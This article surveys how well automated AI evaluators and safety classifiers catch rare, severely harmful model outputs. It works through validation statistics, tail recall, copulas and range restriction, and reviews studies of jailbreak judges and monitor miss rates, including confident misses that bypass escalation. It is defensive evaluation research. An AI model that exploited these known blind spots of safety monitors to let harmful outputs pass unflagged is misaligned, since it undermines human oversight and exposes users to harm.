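# Testing whether AI evaluators catch the rare, most harmful outputs

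## Automated evaluators and the rare outputs that matter most

An automated evaluator is a program that scores the outputs of an AI system in place of a human rater. Developers use evaluators to estimate how harmful, accurate or persuasive a model's outputs are, to compare successive versions of a model, and to pick out logged conversations for people to read. The score stands in for a reference judgement, which is either the rating a qualified person would give the same output or the way real people would respond to it.

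Before relying on an evaluator, developers usually compare its judgements with a sample of reference judgements and report an average, such as the percentage of items on which the evaluator and human raters agreed. This average is a sensible summary for most outputs, but serious harm tends to occur in a very small share of them, and getting those few wrong barely changes the average. An evaluator can therefore pass an ordinary validation and still miss most of the outputs its developers most wanted to find.

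### Why developers replace human raters

Human rating is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compared human and model grading in a small pilot. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays on a six-point scale, which took about five hours and cost $300 per grader. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, used the same rubric to grade 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, and its grades were slightly closer to the experts' grades than the assistants' were. At crowd-work rates, the human grading would have cost about $80, still about 400 times as much as the model. The comparison favours the model in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of the expert grades needed to check both.

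There are too many outputs for people to review them all. At the pilot's rates, a million outputs would take more than 100,000 hours of human work and cost about $6.4 million, compared with roughly $4,000 for the model. A million outputs is also few for a company like OpenAI, which announced in July 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People can read only a small fraction of what so many users receive, and an automated evaluator usually selects that fraction.

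### The kinds of evaluator

The most flexible kind is the prompted AI judge, a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions and returns a grade. The simplest set-up that Dev and colleagues tried was also the most accurate overall. It used a single prompt containing the grading instruction, a description of each possible score, the question and the response to grade. A prompted judge needs no extra training, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. Its known biases include a preference for its own outputs and sensitivity to length and to the order of the options. Some developers use several judges, called a jury, and take the majority vote.

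A trained safety classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. It writes no text, so it needs little enough compute to run over large logs. The continuous scores also let a team choose its threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. On the researchers' own benchmark, the classifier and a much larger prompted model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had almost the same F1 score on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%). F1 combines the share of harmful items flagged with the share of flags that are right. But when the researchers allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier flagged 78.6% of the harmful ones and the prompted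 model 46.6%. The prompted model's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit misses many real violations.

Classifiers still depend on AI judges. A jury of AI judges labeled 60,361 of the classifier's training records and matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The classifier can learn errors that the judges share.

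The third kind, the simulated audience, predicts how people would react to a text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique of the practice, describes the usual method, in which a prompt contains a description of a person or group, then a stimulus such as a short story, then a questionnaire for the imagined person to answer. The reference judgement here may be something people did. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took 2,892 pairs of headlines from randomised tests on the news site Upworthy and asked language models which headline in each pair had drawn more clicks. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, picked the winner 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's far larger Opus 5.5 scored 72.1%. After training on records of real clicks, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5%. Without that training, it had favoured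 headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks.

For persuasion, a change of mind is the nearest equivalent of a click. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models' judgements with arguments from an online debate forum where participants confirmed when an argument had changed their view.

### How developers validate an evaluator

Four measures do most of the work.

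- Percent agreement is the share of items to which the evaluator and the human rater give the same label.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.
- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it measures whether the evaluator puts the items in the same order as people do.
- Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label; it equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

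*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, based its synthesis on agreement rate, kappa and correlation because studies report them so widely. Researchers validate simulated audiences in more varied ways. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that compared whole distributions of answers, and others that correlated a message's effect on simulated people with its effect on real people.

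*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, includes a typical validation of an AI judge. Six annotators and the judge labelled whether model responses violated a rubric. The judge agreed with the humans 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the humans agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). On these figures, the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, and many developers would do no further validation.

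However, these measures can give different results. Correlation does not detect a judge that is uniformly too harsh, so Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 language models on kappa as well as correlation. Of the 36 that passed the correlation test, 27 also passed the kappa test. Percent agreement has a different weakness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases where percent agreement between judges was high but chance-corrected agreement was near or below zero. This happens when one label dominates, because two judges who give nearly everything the same label will nearly always agree.

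Kappa doesn't measure what share of the harmful items a judge catches, either. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies by AI counsellors, an AI judge reached a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39 with expert annotators, yet it flagged 92% to 95% of the replies the experts considered harmful. A pooled kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users who show signs of psychosis, reports a kappa of 0.74 between a jury of AI judges and the human consensus, but the kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

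Average agreement is enough when the decision depends on averages. If a developer is ranking models on the ordinary quality of their answers, for example, a few bad misjudgements would rarely change the order. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong AI judges approximated human preferences on general chat, and for that purpose it hardly matters how the judge handles one output in two hundred.

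### Ten thousand outputs, fifty of them harmful

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, and human experts would rate 50 of them seriously harmful. Those 50 are the tail, the small set of items whose reference judgement passes a stated level of severity or persuasiveness. An evaluator flags 20 of the 50, along with 30 harmless outputs. The 30 tail items it doesn't flag are misses, and it correctly leaves the other 9,920 harmless outputs unflagged.

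| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that belong to the tail | 50 of 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Tail recall | Share of tail items that the evaluator flags at a stated threshold | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that belong to the tail | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | Share of items outside the tail that the evaluator flags | 30 of 9,950 = 0.3% |
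| Flag rate | Share of all items that the evaluator flags | 50 of 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the evaluator labels correctly | 9,940 of 10,000 = 99.4% |

An accuracy of 99.4% is worse than the 99.5% a program would score by never flagging anything. Kappa gives a better warning, at 0.40 here, because chance alone would produce agreement on 99.0% of the items. But kappa combines misses and false alarms into one number, so a tester cannot tell from it which is the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found the same problem with accuracy when they asked language models to predict whether an AI agent's actions would lead to a safety violation. When most of the records were harmless, accuracy stayed high even though the models missed a substantial fraction of the risky cases.

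A small validation set makes the problem worse. *EUDAIMONIA* used 90 items for its check. A random sample of 90 from these 10,000 outputs would contain less than one tail item on average, so its agreement figure would give almost no information about tail recall.

Recall and precision are equal in the table only because the evaluator flags as many items as the tail contains. In practice they can differ widely. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The classifier had 99.3% precision but 73.6% recall, so it missed 1,520 harmful prompts.

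That precision figure also depends heavily on the test set, nine-tenths of which was harmful. The classifier flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. If it kept the same recall and false-positive rate on the 10,000 outputs above, it would flag about 37 of the 50 harmful ones and about 480 harmless ones, and its precision would be 7%. Precision does drop like this on real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers for Polish, contrasts test sets that were 44% or 100% harmful with real user traffic, of which only a few percent was harmful. One widely available classifier had a precision of 11.4% on that traffic.

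Precision thus depends on both the evaluator and the prevalence of harmful outputs. Recall and the false-positive rate change less from one mixture to another, provided that both mixtures contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless items. The flag rate determines how many outputs people must review. At a flag rate of 0.5%, reviewers would receive 5,000 of every million outputs, and with Llama Guard's figures they would receive about 52,000.

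### How often harm occurs, and how much of it the evaluator flags

Prevalence is how often the model produces serious harm, and tail recall is the share of that harm the evaluator flags. Prevalence describes the model and the people who use it, while tail recall describes the evaluator. The two are easily confused because prevalence is usually measured with the evaluator.

In the example, a developer who simply counted flags would report that 0.5% of outputs are seriously harmful. That figure is correct only because the 30 false alarms happen to equal the 30 misses. A more careful developer would have people check the 50 flags, confirm 20 of them and report a rate of 0.2%, but the true rate is 2.5 times as high. Changes in the flag rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate halves with a new version of the model, the model may have become safer, or its harmful outputs may have become harder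 for the evaluator to recognise.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a real example of both questions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including the potential to distort a user's view of reality. A severe rating on that scale covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs, and 0.076% of conversations received it. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

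On the second question, Sharma and colleagues report that the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, and that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Both results are respectable, but neither measures tail recall for severe cases. The 90% figure combines moderate and severe cases, and a severe conversation that the model rated "moderate" still counts as within one level.

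A missed output reaches its user without anyone being alerted, and the developer learns nothing from it. Without an estimate of recall, the developer also can't rely on a low count of flags in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These misses matter because of the scale. Suppose that all 76,000 daily cases are genuine. If the whole pipeline has a tail recall of 90%, the true number is about 84,000, and about 8,000 severe conversations go unnoticed each day. If recall were 40%, as in the invented example, the true number would be 190,000 and 114,000 would go unnoticed, but the published rate would still be 0.076%.

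## Why a good correlation can hide missed harms

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree across a whole sample, while tail recall depends only on the few items at the top. The evaluator in the example above flagged 20 of the 50 harmful outputs. If its scores and the experts' scores had followed a joint bell curve, that result would correspond to a correlation of about 0.84, which many developers would take as good evidence that the evaluator could replace human raters. Under the same assumption, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 would find only about 5 of the 50.

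### How far two top fractions overlap

Suppose human raters and an evaluator each give every output a severity score, and the two scores are jointly normal with correlation r. Each set of scores then follows a bell curve. Among outputs with the same human score, the evaluator's scores follow a narrower bell curve whose mean changes linearly with the human score. The tail is the top fraction q of outputs by human score, and the evaluator flags the top fraction q by its own score. Because these two groups are the same size, tail recall and precision both equal the fraction of each group that is also in the other.

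To calculate the overlap, measure both scores in standard deviations from their means. Let z be the cutoff that a fraction q of outputs exceed, which is 1.28 for the top 10%, 2.33 for the top 1% and 3.09 for the top 0.1%. The probability that an output exceeds z on both scores is

P(both > z) = 1 / (2π√(1 − r²)) × ∫∫ exp(−(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (2(1 − r²))) dx dy,

where x and y both run from z to infinity. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, use this integral to study extreme moves in financial markets. Dividing it by q gives tail recall:

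| Correlation | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 54% | 44% |

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 misses about two-thirds of the worst 10% of outputs and about 95% of the worst 0.1%. Even one with a correlation of 0.9 misses nearly half of the worst 1%. But an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 still finds over 50 times as many of the worst 0.1% as random flagging would, which makes it useful for collecting examples of serious harm.

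The overlap shrinks because outputs with extreme human scores tend to get less extreme evaluator scores. At a correlation of 0.5, outputs that people score 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, the top-0.1% cutoff, get an average evaluator score of 1.55. Evaluator scores for these outputs have a standard deviation of 0.87 around that average, so about 4% of them reach the cutoff. Outputs at the top-10% cutoff of 1.28 get an average evaluator score of 0.64, and about 23% of them reach that cutoff. As the tail gets smaller, the gap between the average evaluator score and the cutoff widens but the spread stays the same, so a smaller share of outputs reach the cutoff.

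A team can recover some of the missed items by flagging more outputs than the tail contains. If the same evaluator flags its top 10%, it catches about 52% of the human top 1%. Reviewers then have ten times as many outputs to read, and only about 5% of those belong to the tail.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in hiring. In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables showing what share of the applicants selected by a test would succeed in the job, given the test's correlation with job performance. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for the software package personnelSelectionUtility, includes an example in which half of all applicants would succeed, the correlation is 0.35 and the employer hires the top 20%. About 70% of those hired succeed, but they are only 28% of the applicants who would have succeeded. Even a perfect test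 would find only 40% of them, because the employer hires so few people. An employer can usually accept missing some good applicants, but a safety team is looking for the very items that an evaluator misses.

The documentation also warns users to treat normality as a modelling assumption. Harm scores are not normally distributed, since most outputs get the lowest possible rating. This skew matters less than it seems, because the overlap depends only on the order of the items. Stretching or squeezing either scale without changing the order leaves the overlap unchanged. It matters more whether the two orderings agree at the top as closely as they would under the normal model.

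### Tail dependence

A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the ranks of two variables are related, separate from each variable's own distribution. Two evaluators can have the same correlation with human scores but very different copulas. The coefficient of tail dependence measures the difference at the extreme. It is the value that the overlap approaches as the top fraction shrinks towards zero.

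Under the normal model this value is zero for any correlation below 1, as Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, a textbook chapter for financial engineers, explains. An approximation for large z, which Malevergne and Sornette derive, shows why. The probability that both scores exceed z falls roughly as exp(−z²/(1 + r)), while q falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). Their ratio therefore contains the factor

exp(−z²(1 − r) / (2(1 + r))),

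which goes to zero as z grows, unless r is exactly 1. A high correlation only slows the decline.

Malevergne and Sornette show that under the normal model with a positive correlation, joint extremes remain more common than they would be for independent variables, however far out one looks. Ruppert therefore goes too far in describing variables with zero tail dependence, such as these, as behaving as if they were independent in the extreme tail. The table above fits Malevergne and Sornette's result. The overlap falls between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, but its ratio to the overlap expected by chance grows from about 3 to over 50.

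The Student t copula behaves differently. One can build it by drawing two correlated normal variables and dividing both by the same random number. When that number happens to be close to zero, both variables become extreme together. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, with smaller values producing more joint extremes. Ruppert and *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) both give the formula for its tail dependence:

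λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r))),

where T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the expression in brackets is −1.29, T is about 0.127, and λ is about 25%. With 10 degrees of freedom it is about 8%. At a cutoff such as the top 1% the overlap is somewhat higher than this limit, according to *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013).

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 might catch 5% of the worst 0.1% of outputs, or more than 25% of them. The higher figure is plausible for an evaluator that does well on blatant cases. Almost any evaluator may give the maximum harm score to a reply that gives complete instructions for a poison and urges the user to try them, while most of the disagreement that lowers the correlation concerns mild rudeness or borderline advice.

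The opposite can also happen. Malevergne and Sornette study a model in which one variable equals a multiple of the other plus independent noise. Here the human score can be the signal and the evaluator's score the signal plus noise. The result depends on which of the two produces more extreme values:

- If the signal has the heavier tail, the overlap approaches 100%, because the noise is negligible beside the worst outputs.
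- If the noise has the heavier tail, the overlap approaches zero, because the evaluator's very highest scores mostly come from its own large errors.
- If both follow t distributions with the same ν, the overlap settles at r^ν / (r^ν + (1 − r²)^(ν/2)). For r = 0.5 and ν = 4 this is 10%, less than half the figure for the t copula with the same correlation and the same ν.

An evaluator has heavy-tailed noise if it occasionally makes very large errors, such as giving a violent scene in a novel its maximum score. Its average agreement with people may still be good because such errors are rare, but the wrongly scored outputs take up places at the top of its list.

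An ordinary validation set can't show which of these models applies. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the human top 1% contains ten items. The normal model with a correlation of 0.5 predicts that about one of them will also be in the evaluator's top ten, and the t copula with ν = 4 predicts about three. Chance could easily produce either count under either model. Even in finance, where data are far more plentiful, *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* treats tail dependence of 5% or less as indistinguishable from zero at the 95% level. Malevergne and Sornette add that choosing a copula in advance largely determines the answer, because each family of copulas either allows tail dependence or rules it out. A developer who fits a normal model to a small sample and uses it to estimate a figure for the top 0.1% has therefore assumed most of the result. Labelling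 more items from the tail is more reliable.

### Range restriction

One way to check for missed harms is to compute the correlation among only the outputs that people rated worst. This correlation is usually much lower than the overall one, but some of the drop is arithmetic, so the drop alone doesn't show that the evaluator fails on serious harm. Correlation compares the variation that two scores share with their total variation, and a sample of similar items has less variation to share. Psychologists call this range restriction.

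The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Write the evaluator's score S as a straight-line function of the human score H plus an error:

S = a + bH + e, where b = r × sd(S) / sd(H) and var(e) = (1 − r²) × var(S).

Now select items by their human scores, so that the standard deviation of H in the sample is u times its value in the full population. Assume that the line stays the same and that the errors are equally large at every level of H. The covariance between S and H is b × u² × var(H), and the variance of S becomes (1 − r² + r²u²) × var(S). Dividing the covariance by the two new standard deviations gives the correlation in the selected sample:

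r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

When u is below 1, r′ is smaller than r, and when u is above 1, it is larger. The table shows an evaluator whose correlation in the full population is 0.5, with normally distributed human scores.

| Items in the sample, chosen by human score | u | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all items | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% only | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% only | 0.31 | 0.18 |
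| Sample spread out by half | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Top 10% and bottom 10%, in equal numbers | 1.80 | 0.72 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A researcher who tested it on the worst 10% of outputs would report a correlation of 0.23 and call it poor, while one who used a mixture of clearly harmful and clearly harmless outputs would report 0.72 and call it good. A much better evaluator, with a true correlation of 0.9, would score only about 0.65 on the worst 10%.

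Correlation inside the tail measures whether an evaluator can rank harmful items by severity, which is a separate skill from separating them from everything else. A weak correlation there therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator misses serious harm. For example, an evaluator that gives every tail item the maximum score and everything else a lower one has 100% tail recall, but its correlation inside the tail is undefined because its scores there don't vary. A strong correlation inside the tail doesn't prove success either. In the signal-plus-noise model, when both parts follow t distributions and the noise has the heavier tail, Malevergne and Sornette find that the correlation among extreme cases approaches 1 while the overlap between the worst items and the highest-scored items approaches zero. The evaluator orders the worst items almost perfectly, but its errors give other items higher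 scores.

The opposite mistake is probably more common in AI safety. Benchmark designers tend to collect unmistakable examples because they are easier to write and label, and such a set has a large u. Adding harmful items to a sample also tends to raise u, which is one reason testers need to record how each item entered the sample.

The formula comes from a long line of work on educational and employment tests. Colleges and employers want to know how well a test predicts later performance, but they can only observe the performance of people they admitted or hired, whose test scores are higher and less varied than those of all applicants. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, trace the problem to Karl Pearson, who noticed it in 1903 while developing the correlation coefficient. Robert Thorndike set out three correction formulas in 1949, and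 Paul Sackett and Hyuckseung Yang reviewed the field in 2000 and catalogued the ways in which restriction can arise. Thorndike's "Case 2", which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* writes out, is the formula above run backwards:

r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²).

Entering 0.23 and 0.41 returns the original 0.5.

The correction for range restriction works only under the conditions assumed in its derivation. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give these as a linear relation with equal error variance, and selection on only one of the two variables. Both conditions are doubtful for AI evaluators. An evaluator may be accurate on blatant harm and erratic on subtle harm, so its errors vary with severity. The items that reach human raters have often been selected in some other way,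 such as by a user complaint, a keyword filter or an earlier classifier.

Selection through a third variable of this kind is called indirect range restriction. Le and Schmidt report that it is far more common than direct restriction, and that correcting for it with the formula for direct restriction typically leaves the correlation too low. Their procedure gave more accurate results in simulations, but it assumes that the third variable is related to one score only through the other. User complaints would meet this assumption if they were related to the evaluator's scores only through the output's actual severity. The assumption would fail if, for example, users complained more about long replies and the evaluator also scored long replies higher.

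Even a perfect correction would recover only the overall correlation, so it would still be unclear what share of the most harmful outputs an evaluator catches. The correction is most useful for checking comparisons between evaluators. If one evaluator has a correlation of 0.65 on a benchmark of extremes and another has 0.5 on ordinary traffic, the difference may come entirely from the samples.

### Differences between prompts

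When an evaluator scores several responses to the same prompt, its scores vary between prompts, because some prompts draw poor responses from every model, and also between responses to the same prompt. Even when its job is to compare responses to the same prompt, an evaluator can get a respectable overall correlation almost entirely from the differences between prompts.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this for best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses to a prompt and a judge picks the one to use. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with four responses per prompt from versions of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated the quality of each response from 0 to 100. The reference judgement was a score between 0 and 1 already in the dataset.

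Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To compare only responses to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its four scores, separately for the judge and the reference, and correlated the differences. This within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

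recovery = (average of the judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average of the best responses − average of random picks).

Measured by average reference scores, the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, where 0% is no better than random selection and 100% is perfect selection. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The overall figure of 0.47 came mostly from the prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a sum of two parts:

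r(overall) = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19).

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only about 0.06, so the first must account for the other 0.41. If the judge had rated prompts just as well but ordered the four responses to each one at random, its overall correlation would still have been about 0.41, but its recovery would have been zero.

Tied scores made selection harder. The judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt got identical scores. Landesberg gives an example of four responses whose reference scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks one at random and gets 0.74 on average instead of the available 0.90. In an idealised case with normally distributed scores and no ties, recovery would equal the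 within-prompt correlation, or 27%. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, though unequal errors and unusual extremes may also contribute.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge nearly always chose a winner in direct comparison and was right 78.5% of the time. It evidently could tell many of these responses apart even though it had given them the same score. The gain is somewhat overstated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which the judge almost always recognised.

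The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses per prompt and every pair compared. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the gain with separate scores and 12.3% with pairwise comparison, while GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens, and a developer would need to test it on the actual task before adopting it.

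Landesberg's data also show how a validation set can make a judge look better than it is. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four responses.

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges that Landesberg compared on a shared set of 500 prompts. The gap was smallest in relative terms for GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.56 overall and 0.47 within prompts. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 and 0.70, and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. On a set of mathematics problems, where the reference was whether an answer was correct, only 30% of the reference variance lay between prompts. The gap there was narrower, at 0.38 overall and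 0.30 within prompts, as expected, because differences between prompts had less room to inflate the overall figure.

Better judges did tend to have higher overall correlations, so the correlation is somewhat informative. But Landesberg also sketches a proof that this correlation alone cannot determine recovery. For any overall correlation between 0 and 1, one can construct data with that correlation and any level of recovery from 0% to 100% by changing how much of the variance lies between prompts.

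Recalibration doesn't solve the problem either. Developers often adjust an evaluator's scores with a curve that preserves their order, so that the scores match human ratings more closely. Across the five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. Tail recall would also stay the same, because if the order of the outputs doesn't change, the top 1% contains the same outputs and the evaluator misses the same harms.

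Landesberg studied ordinary answer quality and the choice of the best response, so the 21.0% figure isn't an estimate of tail recall for harm. But the mechanism could easily arise in safety testing, because harmful responses cluster around certain topics. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs answer questions about dangerous subjects, and 50 of those give real help with causing harm while the rest are refusals or safe replies. A judge that reacts only to the subject gives all 500 the same high score and everything else a low one. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.31 with the experts' labels, although it cannot distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer on the same subject. If reviewers have time to read only 50 outputs, they get an arbitrary 50 of the 500, of which an average of 5 are harmful.

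## What current safety evaluators miss when checked against better labels

The most direct way to find what an evaluator misses is to have people label a set of outputs and count the harmful ones it failed to flag. Several research groups have done this since late 2025 and found recall from 6% to more than 99%, depending on the evaluator, its instructions and the outputs they chose. But every harmful output counts equally in nearly all of these figures, and very few studies looked separately at the most severe ones.

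### Recall across all harmful responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four evaluators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Researchers use it to study jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. One evaluator was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short prompt to answer yes or no.

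The published figures imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, which is enough to work out the last two columns below.

| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | Harmful responses missed | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 7 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 95 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 223 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 254 | 3% |

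Researchers usually report the flag rate as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. The true rate here was 45%, but a researcher using the smallest model as judge would report 3% for the same responses. Checking precision would not reveal the error, because the two models with the lowest recall had the highest precision.

These results don't show that prompted judges in general miss most harm. Gao did not test any of the most capable models available and did not tune the prompts, so some of the low recall may come from their wording. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it.

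Other prompted judges have done much better. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, a 2026 paper on safety and the internal workings of language models, one author labelled 624 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 366 harmful responses and flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones. Its instructions covered several borderline cases, such as usable harmful advice with a disclaimer, which still counted as harmful. The task was narrow, though, because all the responses came from two kinds of jailbreak. The labels also came from one person, who applied the study's own definition of harm.

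By contrast, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, found that its judge erred mostly by flagging safe responses. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, flagged 175 of the 177 responses that a human annotator considered unsafe when the agents used their memory. It also flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones, so a team using it would have more to review.

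Trained classifiers also vary in how many harmful items they miss. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average. ShieldGemma missed some items because its policy covers only four types of harm, and one of the test datasets contains many others. Before using such a classifier, a developer should check whether its definition of harm matches their own.

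An evaluator's most worrying misses are the confident ones, because many systems use a second evaluator only when the first is unsure. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The system accepts any verdict in which Jev is at least 93% confident and sends the rest to a stronger judge. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 (11.2%), so the stronger judge would not be used to check them. Jev never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but increased the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge from 19.4% to 63%.

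### How the choice of outputs changes the result

Recall in a validation set can be much higher than recall in use. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its GPT-4o-mini judge on 100 responses the judge had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. Two authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 93%, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful responses that the judge had called safe.

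The judge found 99 of the 112 harmful responses in this sample, a recall of 88%. That figure depends on the judge having flagged exactly half of the sample. If it flagged only 10% of responses in ordinary use, and 13% of those it passed were harmful, as in the sample, its recall would be about 46%, because it would pass nine responses for every one it flagged. The researchers deserve credit for labelling unflagged responses too, since checking only the flagged ones would have found one error in a hundred.

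Only one of these studies, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), labelled a random sample of everyday traffic. It examined the social network Bluesky, which labels harmful posts using both automation and human review. The paper's coauthors agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In another 1,000 posts drawn at random, they considered 4.5 times as many harmful as the service did, which gives the service a recall of 22%. The labels include mild ones such as "rude", so the 22% does not estimate recall for serious harm.

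### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes the error rates of its own evaluator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. A panel of language models gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it would help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either rating makes the response a violation.

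When checked against human labels for 859 responses, the panel had judged 16.4% of the hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had deliberately accepted more false alarms to keep the miss rate low. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but only one person labelled the rest. All 859 responses came from only 15 original requests. The researchers also used them to choose between candidate panels, so the chosen panel's error rates are probably somewhat higher on new responses.

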